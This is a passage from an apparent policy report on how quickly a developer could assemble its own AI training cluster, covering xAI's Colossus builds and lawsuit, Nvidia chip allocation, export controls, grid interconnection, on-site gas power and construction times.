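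The first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 draw about 210 megawatts, and xAI says it installed them in 91 days. A second group of 110,000, drawing 220 megawatts, took 64 days to install. Both groups use Blackwell chips, which provide about 2.5 H100e each, so each group has more than eight times the capacity of the reference cluster.

As in Memphis the year before, the 91-day count covers only part of the project. According to Measured AI, the building came online in January 2026, nearly 11 months after xAI bought the warehouse. Epoch AI's estimate of xAI's chips at the end of 2025 suggests that the first group was in place by December. Even if so, 91 days is less than a third of the time between the purchase and that date.

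A third building went faster. xAI bought another warehouse on December 19, 2025, less than a mile from the Southaven power plant, and had it online before the end of March. With the power plant already nearby, this took at most 102 days from purchase to operation, about as long as the 122 days for the first Colossus, though xAI may have started work before the sale closed. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) counts this building as part of Colossus 2, while Measured AI calls it Colossus 3. At the end of March the three buildings had roughly 1 gigawatt of computing equipment: 300 megawatts at Colossus 1, 450 at the second building and 250 at the third.

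The method was also cheap, at least by the company's own accounting. An early draft of SpaceX's stock market filing gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two groups of chips at Colossus 2, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. SpaceX later removed the figure. That is about $5,000 per chip, far less than the chips cost, so it must cover only the building and its power and cooling equipment. SpaceX's AI division spent $12.7 billion on capital projects in 2025.

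### The Southaven lawsuit

Mississippi's environmental regulator made the fast start at Colossus 2 possible. In a letter to xAI dated July 29, 2025, it classed the Southaven turbines as "mobile sources" that needed no air permits, as long as each stayed on its trailer and left within 12 months. In March 2026 the regulator issued a permit for a permanent plant of 41 turbines, but that permit does not cover the temporary ones.

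The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups take polluters to court. The complaint lists at least 27 turbines with a capacity of 495 megawatts and asks for pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, according to Stan (2026) in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. Southaven residents filed a separate proposed class action over noise, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

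xAI kept adding turbines after the NAACP sued. There were 57 by mid-May and 59 in June. An expert for the NAACP calculated that the 57 could emit about 5,300 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, compared with 230 tons for a TVA gas plant in Memphis of roughly the same output as the planned permanent plant. The 5,300 tons is a potential maximum, and no court has ruled on it. Only 14 of the 57 turbines had the catalytic equipment that removes most nitrogen oxides.

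xAI replied that it had relied on the regulator's letter. It also argued that lawsuits by private groups under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional. The federal government took its side. On June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, on the ground that the suit threatened national, economic and energy security. The military had by then put a version of Grok to use in choosing targets, and the government cited this work as a reason to keep the power on.

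The court has mostly ruled against both. On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the suit but denied it the power to end the suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the department does have that power, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026).

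On October 30 Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources and that the regulator's letter does not bind the court. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out that this decision only lets the case proceed. It neither establishes that xAI broke the law nor orders it to switch anything off.

By the time of that ruling, xAI had been installing and running turbines at Southaven for about 14 months, long enough for four 90-day training runs. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement from the NAACP's lawyers, calls these suits "often a last resort" for communities when regulators fail to act. Such suits may eventually force a site to install pollution controls or pay penalties, but this one has been too slow to interrupt a training run.

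### Could another developer repeat it?

xAI has now repeated the method twice, which rules out luck as the explanation for Colossus 1. Whether it would work for anyone else depends on how xAI obtained each thing it needed.

A rich developer could buy much of it. Empty factories and warehouses are for sale or rent, and contractors can fit them out. Liquid-cooled racks and large batteries are sold commercially. The first Memphis substation cost only about $35 million, which xAI paid up front and is recovering through rebates on its electricity bill. The reference cluster would also be far easier to build than Colossus. It needs about 48 megawatts, and the substation that already served the Electrolux plant could reportedly deliver up to 50. TVA's board has to approve a supply only if it exceeds 100 megawatts. A developer that wanted only 32,000 H100s might therefore have run them at the same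 factory with few or no turbines, and without the political attention that Colossus attracted.

xAI also benefited from its link to Tesla and the goodwill of suppliers and governments. Musk could draw on Tesla for chips and batteries. Nvidia treated the project as a joint achievement, and vendors sent their engineers to Memphis. City officials agreed to the site quickly, Mississippi's regulator exempted the turbines, and the state's governor and the Justice Department later defended them. A developer could not get this treatment with money alone, and the kind of developer a cloud cutoff is meant to stop, one that governments regard as dangerous, would be especially unlikely to get it.

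Some of the equipment xAI used has also become harder to get, partly because of xAI's own demand. SemiAnalysis reports that xAI accounted for 67% of the order book of Solaris, a turbine rental firm, or about 1,140 megawatts. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy another $2 billion worth of mobile turbines. Buyers of power equipment and the newest chips now face long waits. Brown's ruling has also made it risky for a new project to rely on the permit exemption, at least in Mississippi.

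These shortages matter less at the size of the reference cluster. A site with 15 megawatts of its own would need 33 more, which two turbines of the type permitted in Memphis could supply, with a third as a spare. A well-funded developer that already had its chips and a suitable building could plausibly match xAI's four months. The 122 days don't show how long a developer without them would take, because xAI's count began after it had secured both the factory and a supply of chips.

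## Getting the chips

A developer that wants to own a cluster needs a chipmaker willing to sell it thousands of accelerators, and in late 2026 demand exceeds supply. In August, on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), NVIDIA forecast that its revenue would grow about 70% in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. Its customers' plans implied growth of about 100%. If both figures are right, NVIDIA can fill about 85% of the demand (1.7 divided by 2.0). *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the company raised its forecast to 75% in November, which would bring the share to about 87%. The real shortfall may be smaller, because customers who fear a shortage have a reason to overstate their needs. NVIDIA still expects supply to limit its sales at least until the end of fiscal 2028.

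### From design to delivery

An accelerator passes through several companies before it reaches a data center. The production times in the table are rough industry norms for an order that already has a place on the production line. A buyer without a place has to wait for one first.

| Step | Main limit in late 2026 | Production time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | One new Nvidia platform a year | None for a standard chip, two to three years for a custom one |
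| Wafer production | Shortage of TSMC's most advanced capacity | Three to four months |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three major suppliers, prices still rising | About six months, alongside the wafers |
| Advanced packaging | About 130,000 wafers a month at TSMC | One to two months |
| Server assembly and shipment | Supply of finished chips | Several weeks |

Most buyers choose a standard chip. Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, began shipping in volume in the quarter ending in October 2026, and the company plans successors for 2027 and 2028. OpenAI has designed its own chip, Jalapeño, but companies with custom designs still have to compete for factory capacity and memory.

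The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC etches the circuits onto silicon wafers for Nvidia and most of Nvidia's rivals. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC's two most advanced processes, 3 nm and 2 nm, were both short of capacity in September. Nvidia and Apple take most of that capacity. Amazon's chip division has recently secured more 3 nm capacity, so a newer customer can obtain some, but few have Amazon's purchasing power.

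High-bandwidth memory is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. It has become the most expensive bottleneck of 2026. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly because of memory, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027*. They reached $390 billion by the end of October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia's sales and profit margin forecasts for fiscal 2028 imply production costs of about $200 billion that year, so the commitments would cover nearly two years of output at that rate. Some of the agreements run to the end of the decade.

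The shortage has also raised prices. Nvidia expects memory costs to cut its gross margin from 75% to 71% or 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, and its own price increases take effect the following quarter. Futurum Group reports that some customers have been told that server prices will rise by more than 15%. A rich developer can absorb that, but a new chipmaker has a harder problem because it needs memory that suppliers may already have promised to Nvidia. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that other companies would find such commitments hard to match.

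Packaging joins the processor and the memory. TSMC's method, called CoWoS, places them side by side on a shared layer of silicon. In July, TSMC's chief executive described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). According to *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026), TSMC should reach about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and plans to double that by 2028. It cannot expand much faster because new packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*).

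The finished package also needs a substrate, the small circuit board underneath it. In November Nvidia announced that the Taiwanese firm Kinsus would expand the substrate capacity it reserves for Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Production should start in the second half of 2027, but the full increase is not due until the third quarter of 2028.

Companies such as Foxconn then build the chips into servers and racks. A standard Vera Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs. Kerravala reports that hyperscalers brought their first Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took.

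The whole sequence would take eight or nine months from scratch, most of it spent on memory. But Nvidia begins production based on forecasts and held $32 billion of inventory at the end of July, so it can deliver much sooner to a customer it wants to serve.

### Whom Nvidia serves first

Nvidia says it allocates chips first come, first served. According to SemiWiki's summary of the April interview, Huang said that Nvidia looks at a customer's demand forecast and purchase order, checks whether its data center is ready, and then allocates chips by order date. A customer whose site isn't finished may have to let others go first. Huang said that Nvidia does not sell to the highest bidder, as Liang also reports in *Nvidia says GPU allocation follows first-come, first-served principle, not highest bidder*.

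Even if Nvidia applies it honestly, this rule favors established customers. A hyperscaler can share forecasts years ahead and usually has a building with power. Amazon's cloud division, for example, is installing another 2 million Nvidia GPUs between August 2026 and July 2028, an average of 250,000 per quarter. A new developer has no track record to make its forecast credible, and Huang said in August that securing land, power and a building often takes two or three years.

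Nvidia also seems to enforce the site requirement after assigning chips. It can take them back if the data center falls behind schedule, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). The article is a secondhand account of a report that Nvidia declined to comment on.

Even in a shortage, Nvidia has been giving some large, creditworthy buyers extra time to pay. An unknown buyer is unlikely to get the same terms and would probably have to pay a large part in advance.

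Nvidia's investments are harder to reconcile with a simple queue. It has put nearly $50 billion into frontier AI developers and guarantees some of their computing costs. It expects developers it backs to account for about a quarter of its business in the coming year. It has also disclosed more than $170 billion of backing for neoclouds, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*. This doesn't prove that Nvidia moves these companies ahead of others, but the money helps them place large orders early and finish their sites, which helps them get chips under the stated rule.

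Nvidia has denied favoritism for years. Huang assured investors in February 2024 that the company allocates chips fairly (Fortune, 2024), and in August 2026 its finance chief, Colette Kress, called Nvidia "a neutral partner" to neoclouds and national projects. Its sales partly support this. In the quarter to October, customers other than hyperscalers accounted for $47.5 billion of its $107.6 billion in data center revenue, almost three times as much as a year earlier. But that group includes neoclouds that rent their capacity back to hyperscalers, so the figure overstates how many chips independent owners receive.

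IBTimes UK's *Shopify CEO Admits No Insider Knowledge Yet Claims Jensen Huang Leaves Profits* (2026) relays a claim by Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, that Huang may have reserved GPUs for smaller startups. Lütke acknowledged that the story was secondhand and unverified. If the story is true, one executive's preferences could decide who got chips. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* describes Huang's close personal interest in how Nvidia divided chips among its cloud customers. He resigned in November over personal conduct, but Kress, now also interim chief executive, has promised continuity.

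### Google, AMD and Huawei

A developer that Nvidia turned away would have few other sellers to try. Google designs the TPU with Broadcom, which supplies the finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025, and cites an analyst's view that Google could not get enough of them and had to buy many Nvidia GPUs. Broadcom plans to sell TPUs to outside customers, which would give developers another way to own chips. But a buyer would need Google's consent as well as Broadcom's, and Google might not want to supply a competitor that isn't also a major cloud customer.

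AMD sells its accelerators more conventionally, and as the smaller seller it has more reason to welcome a new customer. Epoch AI estimates that most of AMD's AI chips went to Meta and Microsoft in 2024. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD to get a larger share of TSMC's packaging capacity in 2027. But the bank attributes the increase to processors for AI agents, so AMD may not have many more accelerators to sell.

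AMD and Google both rely on TSMC, so the packaging shortage affects them too. Huawei's production is largely separate, which makes it the most important alternative for buyers in China. Epoch AI knows of no significant sales of Huawei's AI chips outside China. Huawei leads the Chinese market by rated speed, but Epoch warns that rated speed may not match performance in real use. A Chinese buyer might therefore need more chips than an H100e count suggests, and would still need Huawei and the Chinese government to approve of the project.

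### How long would two buyers wait?

The reference cluster of 32,000 H100e and a 1-gigawatt campus show how much the size of an order matters. The campus would hold about 900,000 H100e if it had the same ratio of computing to power as OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The reference cluster would need about 13,000 Blackwell chips, at about 2.5 H100e each, in 180 racks. If those chips drew as much power as the ones in Colossus 2, the cluster would need only about 25 megawatts.

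Nvidia's revenue gives a rough measure of its output. The company earns about $25 billion for each gigawatt of Blackwell systems and $40 billion for each gigawatt of Vera Rubin. In the quarter to October it sold $20 billion worth of Vera Rubin, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, which leaves about $88 billion of other data center sales. If those were all Blackwell, Nvidia shipped

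20 / 40 + 88 / 25 ≈ 4 gigawatts.

Colossus 2 has about 1.3 million H100e per gigawatt. At that rate, Nvidia's quarterly output was about 5.2 million H100e. Counting separately sold network equipment and processors as accelerators inflates this estimate, while treating Rubin chips as no faster than Blackwells lowers it. If Nvidia makes two-thirds of the world's new AI computing capacity, world production is about 7.8 million H100e a quarter. The two-thirds share is an assumption, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that Nvidia supplies most of the new capacity.

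| | Reference cluster | 1-gigawatt campus |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips needed | 13,000 | 360,000 |
| Share of Nvidia's quarterly output | 0.6% | 17% |
| Share of world quarterly output | 0.4% | 12% |
| Wait for a favored customer | 1 to 3 months | 6 to 14 months |
| Wait for an unknown customer | 2 to 14 months | 18 months or more |

The waits are estimated times until the last chip arrives, assuming the site is ready. Nvidia produces enough chips for the reference cluster in about half a day, so a favored customer would wait mainly for assembly and shipping. The campus would take more than two weeks of Nvidia's entire production. At Amazon's average of 250,000 GPUs a quarter, delivery alone would take four or five months, and production might take up to nine months before that.

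How soon an unknown customer could get chips depends largely on whether the shortage continues. If Nvidia serves its existing customers first until supply catches up, a newcomer might get nothing before early 2028, about 14 months away, and delivery of enough chips for a campus would take several more months. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in late November. A buyer might find 13,000 chips in unsold stock within two or three months, but almost certainly not 360,000. The surplus is too recent to show whether Nvidia's forecast of a long shortage is wrong, and the unsold servers may not be the newest models.

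### Export licenses

A buyer's nationality can rule out a purchase regardless of the queue. The United States controls exports of advanced accelerators, including those that TSMC makes in Taiwan to American designs. Under the basic pattern set in October 2023, American buyers and those in most allied countries need no license, but buyers in China and a wider group of countries, including several in the Middle East and Central Asia, do. The rules apply based on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid them by taking delivery at a foreign subsidiary.

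Licensed chip sales to China are now very small. In the quarter to July, Nvidia earned less than $890 million, under 1% of its data center revenue, from licensed sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is fewer than 30,000 chips for all Chinese customers together, slightly less than one reference cluster. In its forecasts, Nvidia assumes no further sales of data center computing to China.

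Washington has also restricted the overseas rentals that Tencent and other Chinese developers had used. Faisal reports that under a Commerce Department rule in force since November 19, a data center abroad needs a license to supply Chinese-headquartered firms with more than 12 million points of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800 points on the scale used in earlier export rules. If the new rule uses the same scale, the limit is about 760 H100s, a small fraction of the reference cluster. Data centers already over the limit have until February 17, 2027, to comply.

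The rule gives chipmakers a reason to ask who will use their products. According to Faisal, Nvidia now requires neoclouds to disclose their customers and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates chips. An earlier report described a stricter policy, in which Nvidia told cloud companies they could lease its GPUs only to customers it had approved. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* covers that report and Nvidia's denial that it had paused the program.

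### Could a chipmaker's refusal replace a cloud cutoff?

Chip suppliers could largely block a new gigawatt campus by refusing to sell to its developer. Outside China, only a few companies can supply that many accelerators, and they would know about the project many months before it could run. Nvidia already asks for forecasts and checks the site. If Nvidia, AMD, Google and Broadcom all refused, the developer would have no realistic way to fill the campus with new chips. TSMC manufactures for all four, so it could enforce the refusal further up the supply chain.

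A refusal would be much less reliable against a reference cluster. The buyer needs only 0.6% of Nvidia's output for one quarter and could split the order. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, so it may not know who the final buyer is. The buyer could also get servers from other companies that have them to sell because of the recent surplus, or buy used chips. To stop such a purchase, chipmakers would have to track their products through every resale, and customer lists from neoclouds don't let them do that. An American refusal also wouldn't stop a Chinese developer that can buy from Huawei.

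Chipmakers also have little reason to refuse a paying customer on their own initiative. Nvidia owns stakes in several of the developers it would have to turn away, and Google competes with the others. Export controls can force chipmakers to refuse a foreign buyer, but they do not cover sales to an American company for use in the United States.

Refusing to sell chips also differs from a cloud cutoff in timing. A cloud provider can cut off a customer in the middle of a training run, but a chipmaker has to decide before the cluster exists, when the only grounds for refusing may be the buyer's identity and the size of the order.

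## Getting power and a building

A developer with chips on order also needs a building with enough electricity to run them. The reference cluster would draw about 48 megawatts with H100s, or about 25 with Blackwell chips, roughly as much as a large factory. A 1-gigawatt campus would draw as much power as 800,000 American homes. The cluster may fit into a building that already has a large enough power supply. A campus that size almost always needs new lines, new power plants or both, and these usually take longer to get than the chips.

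### How a large user connects to the grid

Interconnection is the approval and construction needed to connect a large electricity user to the grid. In the United States it usually has six steps, though their order varies:

1. **Application.** The developer tells the local utility where the site is, how much power it needs and by when. It usually pays a fee and proves that it controls the land.
2. **Load study.** Engineers add the site to a computer model of the grid. They check whether any line or transformer would overload at times of peak demand, or after another line or a power plant fails.
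3. **Agreement.** The utility and the developer settle how much power the site will get, from what date, and who pays for new equipment.
4. **Deposits.** The developer puts up cash or a bank guarantee, so that other customers don't have to pay for the upgrades if the project collapses.
5. **Network upgrades.** The utility orders transformers and builds substations and lines. For a large site this is normally the longest step.
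6. **Energization.** Technicians test the protective equipment and switch on the supply, often in blocks over several months or years.

Studies are slow partly because each request affects the others. Developers often apply in several places and build in only one, and when a project drops out, the utility may have to redo its analysis for the rest.

The developer normally deals with its local utility, even where a regional operator runs the grid. PJM, the operator for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., has no queue of its own for large users. Utilities report the demand they expect from these customers to PJM, and 12 did so in September 2026, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026).

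### How long the wait is

Approval can take up to a decade in the worst American cases, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Waits vary widely by place, and the official figures don't all measure the same thing.

| Place | Wait | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years for sites above 100 MW | Statement by the utility, Dominion Energy, in 2024 |
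| PJM region | About 2 years for studies alone | PJM, 2026 |
| Texas | New connections paused from August 3, 2026 | Governor's order |
| Memphis | 13 months for Colossus's first 150 MW, almost 23 for approval of the second | Measured from the start of xAI's lease |
| Dublin, Ireland | No new data centers before 2028 unless they bring matching generation or storage | Grid operator and regulator |
| Netherlands, most congested areas | Until the mid-2030s | Grid operators, 2025 |

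Texas used to attract developers who wanted power quickly. By June 2026, its grid operator, ERCOT, had requests to connect 438 gigawatts of load, almost 90% of it from data centers (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). State regulators approved a plan to study the first projects together as "Batch Zero". By August, the requests had reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's peak demand in 2023.

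Governor Greg Abbott then ordered an audit of every data center in the queue and halted new connections in the meantime. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF warned the pause could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centers and cost projects up to $15 billion. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December.

The audit also affects who can build in secret. Patel (2026) reports in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that projects could lose access to the grid if they don't disclose their owners, finances, water use and effect on the community. A state that enforces this rule would know who is behind a new cluster well before it runs, and earlier than most chipmakers would, and could turn the project away. The rule doesn't help against a developer that takes over an existing connection.

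### What the 2026 rule changes do

On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform how they connect large users. FERC wants them to consider faster studies, fairer cost sharing, and new services for sites that generate their own power or can reduce their demand. The orders don't change any operator's rules by themselves, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. They also don't cover ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, because most of the Texas grid is outside FERC's jurisdiction.

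PJM has had the hardest time satisfying FERC. On October 9, FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan that would have let the operator cut power to large users that did not bring matching new generation. FERC held that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

PJM filed a plan on November 16 under which it would study power plants and large users together, cut the study time from two years to one, and require stricter early proof that a project is real. Customers could also get interim service while the utility builds upgrades. PJM has asked FERC to decide within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026).

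Even if FERC agrees, the plan would only speed up the study. The utility would still have to order transformers and build lines, so a developer facing a seven-year wait in Northern Virginia might save one year. Miller, who works for an association of corporate energy buyers, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026) that PJM's single "mega queue" would instead slow connections down. PJM has more data on its own studies than Miller does, but it has a record of plans that did not work as intended, so the promised year is best treated as a target.

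### Taking over an existing connection

The quickest way to get grid power is to buy or lease a site that already has it. xAI did this with the Electrolux factory in Memphis. With Blackwell chips, the reference cluster's 180 racks and their cooling and electrical equipment would fit in a building the size of a supermarket. Many closed factories and warehouses are larger, but few have 25 megawatts of power.

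A closed factory's power supply is not always available to the next owner. The utility may have promised the capacity to someone else, or may require a new study because a data center draws power around the clock. The floor must also support racks that weigh well over a ton each, and the site needs a way to remove the heat.

Former cryptocurrency mines are another option. Bitcoin miners also built large power connections for buildings full of computers, and they have become important suppliers to frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) lists five data center projects for Anthropic, totaling 1,428 megawatts of computing equipment. TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, which all started out in bitcoin mining, sponsor three of the projects, totaling 830 megawatts.

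These sites are valuable mainly for their power connections, permits and equipment on order. A mine's buildings are often simple sheds cooled by fans, with little backup power, so a developer usually has to replace or completely refit them. The owners also know what a connection is worth. TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 are keeping their sites and renting them out for a decade or more of income. A developer that wants to own its building may therefore only be able to get a dedicated lease.

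### Accepting interruptible power

A grid usually has spare capacity except during a few hours of very high demand. A data center that agrees to use less power in those hours can sometimes connect before grid upgrades are complete. FERC has approved such a service for the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. Savalia (2026), in *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives*, predicts that customers prepared to reduce their use will get power first.

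Power interruptions delay a training run only slightly. Under xAI's terms in Memphis, the utility can require it to cut its power use for at most 96 hours a year. Even if all those hours fell within one 90-day run and stopped it completely, the run would take only four days longer, because it can resume from a checkpoint. Interruptions would be worse for a developer that serves customers, since it would have to turn them away or move the work to another site. Batteries and generators could prevent this, but the developer would then need much of the equipment for on-site generation anyway.

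### Generating power on site

Many developers now plan to avoid the wait by building their own power plants, usually fueled by natural gas. Data Center Frontier's *BYOP Moves to the Center of Data Center Strategy* estimates that this speeds up projects by three to five years. Developers pay more for this power than for grid power because they want to start sooner.

Estimates of planned gas capacity differ. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of gas plants planned specifically for data centers. BloombergNEF has tracked 181 gigawatts worldwide, including 165 in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers*. In October 2026, the research firm Cleanview counted over 115 gigawatts at American data centers, up from 97 by August.

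Most of these plants are still proposals. In Cleanview's data, only 4.9 gigawatts (about 4% of the total) were operating and 15.8 gigawatts (about 14%) were under construction. But 4.9 gigawatts could power about 100 reference clusters, so on-site generation is well past the experimental stage it was in when xAI set up its first turbines in Memphis.

The main obstacle is a shortage of machines, for which data centers compete with utilities. Martos reports in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* that the total U.S. gas capacity in development has grown by 50% to 378 gigawatts. Patel (2026) reports in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* that the three largest turbine makers are expanding production and that the Italian firm Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market. The wait times below are rough industry norms from 2025 for a buyer without a place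 in the queue. Some are probably longer now, given the demand since then.

| Equipment | Typical use | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine, over 100 MW | Permanent plant for a campus | 4 to 7 years |
| Small gas turbine, under 60 MW | Temporary or modular plant | 1.5 to 3 years |
| Gas engine, 2 to 20 MW | Modular plant | 1.5 to 2.5 years |
| Large transformer | Converting between grid and site voltage | 2 to 4 years |
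| Switchgear | Distributing power and isolating faults | 1 to 1.5 years, longer for high voltage |

A site with its own power plant still needs switchgear and, if the plant is large, transformers. Gas engines usually generate at a voltage that ordinary site switchgear can handle, so the reference cluster might need no large transformer if it ran on about 20 engines of 2.5 megawatts each, plus a few spares.

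A rich buyer can also skip the queue by taking over someone else's order. In late September 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of Caterpillar gas generators that the Texas firm OnePWR Solutions had ordered about two years earlier but could not afford to complete. *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) relays the Financial Times's account, which relies on one person who knows about the deal. The price includes installation and comes to $2 million per megawatt. At that rate, enough generators for the H100 version of the reference cluster would cost about $96 million, not counting spares.

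The purchase also gives Anthropic more control over its power than a lease would. Better Data Center Project estimates that on-site gas will supply about a quarter of the power at the sites where Anthropic has contracted for computing. But it is not yet clear where the 1.7 gigawatts will go. Deals like this also don't increase the supply of generators, so a developer that can't outbid Anthropic has to wait for a new one, rent one or look for a used one.

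Fuel is another constraint. By a rough calculation, engines supplying 48 megawatts burn about 10 million cubic feet of gas a day, which an industrial pipeline connection can often deliver. Supplying a gigawatt takes about 220 million cubic feet a day, and a campus that size may need its own pipeline, which requires separate permits and construction. The developer then depends on the pipeline company as it would have on the utility.

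### How long construction takes

To build a new data center, the developer first secures land and permits. Contractors then level the site, pour foundations and put up the shell. Next, electricians and plumbers install the power and cooling systems, which is the most labor-intensive stage. Finally, engineers test everything under an artificial load before the servers arrive. On a campus, one building can be in use while crews are still pouring concrete for another.

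The best public record of build times comes from Epoch AI, which tracks frontier data centers through satellite images and permits. In November 2025 it projected that five American campuses would reach 1 gigawatt between about one year and more than three and a half years after construction began, with Colossus 2 the fastest and Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, the slowest. Colossus 2 has since taken longer than projected. In September 2026, about 19 months after xAI bought the first warehouse, Epoch AI put the site's computing equipment at 946 megawatts.

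The first building of a campus can be ready much sooner than the whole.

| Site | Start | First chips running | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, converted factory | March 2024 | July to September 2024 | 4 to 5 months |
| Colossus 2, first warehouse | February 2025 | December 2025 or January 2026 | 10 to 11 months |
| Colossus 2, later warehouse | December 2025 | By end of March 2026 | At most 102 days |
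| Stargate in Abilene, Texas, new buildings | June 2024 | September 2025 | About 15 months |
| Project Rainier in Indiana, new buildings | Mid-2024 | October 2025 | About 16 months |

The xAI times run from the lease or purchase, and the Abilene and Indiana times from the approximate start of construction. The conversions were faster mainly because the building shells already existed. The Abilene and Indiana figures also leave out earlier preparation. Lancium, which developed the Abilene site, had been working on its power supply since about 2021, originally for bitcoin mining. A developer starting today with an empty field would have to add those years to the 15 months.

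### Delays and the turn to smaller sites

Large projects often miss their deadlines. A reporter for The Information who has been visiting construction sites found that many multi-gigawatt projects won't reach full power for years. In November 2025 CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for the year because a developer had fallen behind on a data center. CoreWeave had already arranged the chips and the customer but could not earn anything from them until the building was ready.

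OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by also looking for much smaller sites. CNBC reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was seeking 20 to 30 megawatts at a time in Britain and the Nordic countries, that OpenAI was also looking in the Nordic countries, and that both were in talks in the United States. *OpenAI、Anthropic开始“抢小单”*, 李's Chinese account of the report, quotes Jabez Tan, an analyst at Structure Research, who considers a few megawatts at a site that already has power more practical than waiting for a large block in one place.

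The two companies probably want these sites to run finished models, since they can divide that work among many small clusters. But 20 to 30 megawatts is almost exactly what the reference cluster needs with Blackwell chips, so sites this small can also support a training run of 10^26 operations. They are far more common than gigawatt campuses, but a smaller developer must now compete for them with two of the richest tenants in the industry. Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary leases by June, totaling over 1 gigawatt, according to The Star's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* (2026). That averages about 80 megawatts per site.

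### Local opposition

Local governments control zoning, so residents who oppose a data center can delay or block it even if the utility has power to sell. 李 lists local resistance as one reason large projects take so long in the United States and elsewhere.

On-site generation can strengthen opposition, because residents get a power plant as well as a data center. Near Davis, West Virginia, a developer has a permit for a gas plant that could generate roughly as much power as all the homes in the state use. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a 2025 state law made such projects easier to approve, and quotes a resident who complains that it "removed local control completely". A handful of states have passed similar laws. Developers can avoid hostile towns by building in one of these states, but this limits their choice of sites.

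Opposition is a much smaller risk for the reference cluster. Converting an existing building needs no farmland and perhaps no new power line, and the site may already be zoned for industrial use. The work can also be finished before opponents organize, as it was at xAI's much larger project in Memphis.

### The slowest item at each size

The next table compares the reference cluster, housed in an existing building that has enough power, to a 1-gigawatt campus on new land. The chip waits come from the previous section, and the other waits are estimates based on the cases and lead times above. A developer can work on all the items at once.

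| Item | Reference cluster | 1-gigawatt campus |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power | 0 to 6 months | 3 to 7 years or more |
| On-site generation instead | 1.5 to 2.5 years, or a few months if rented | 2 to 4 years |
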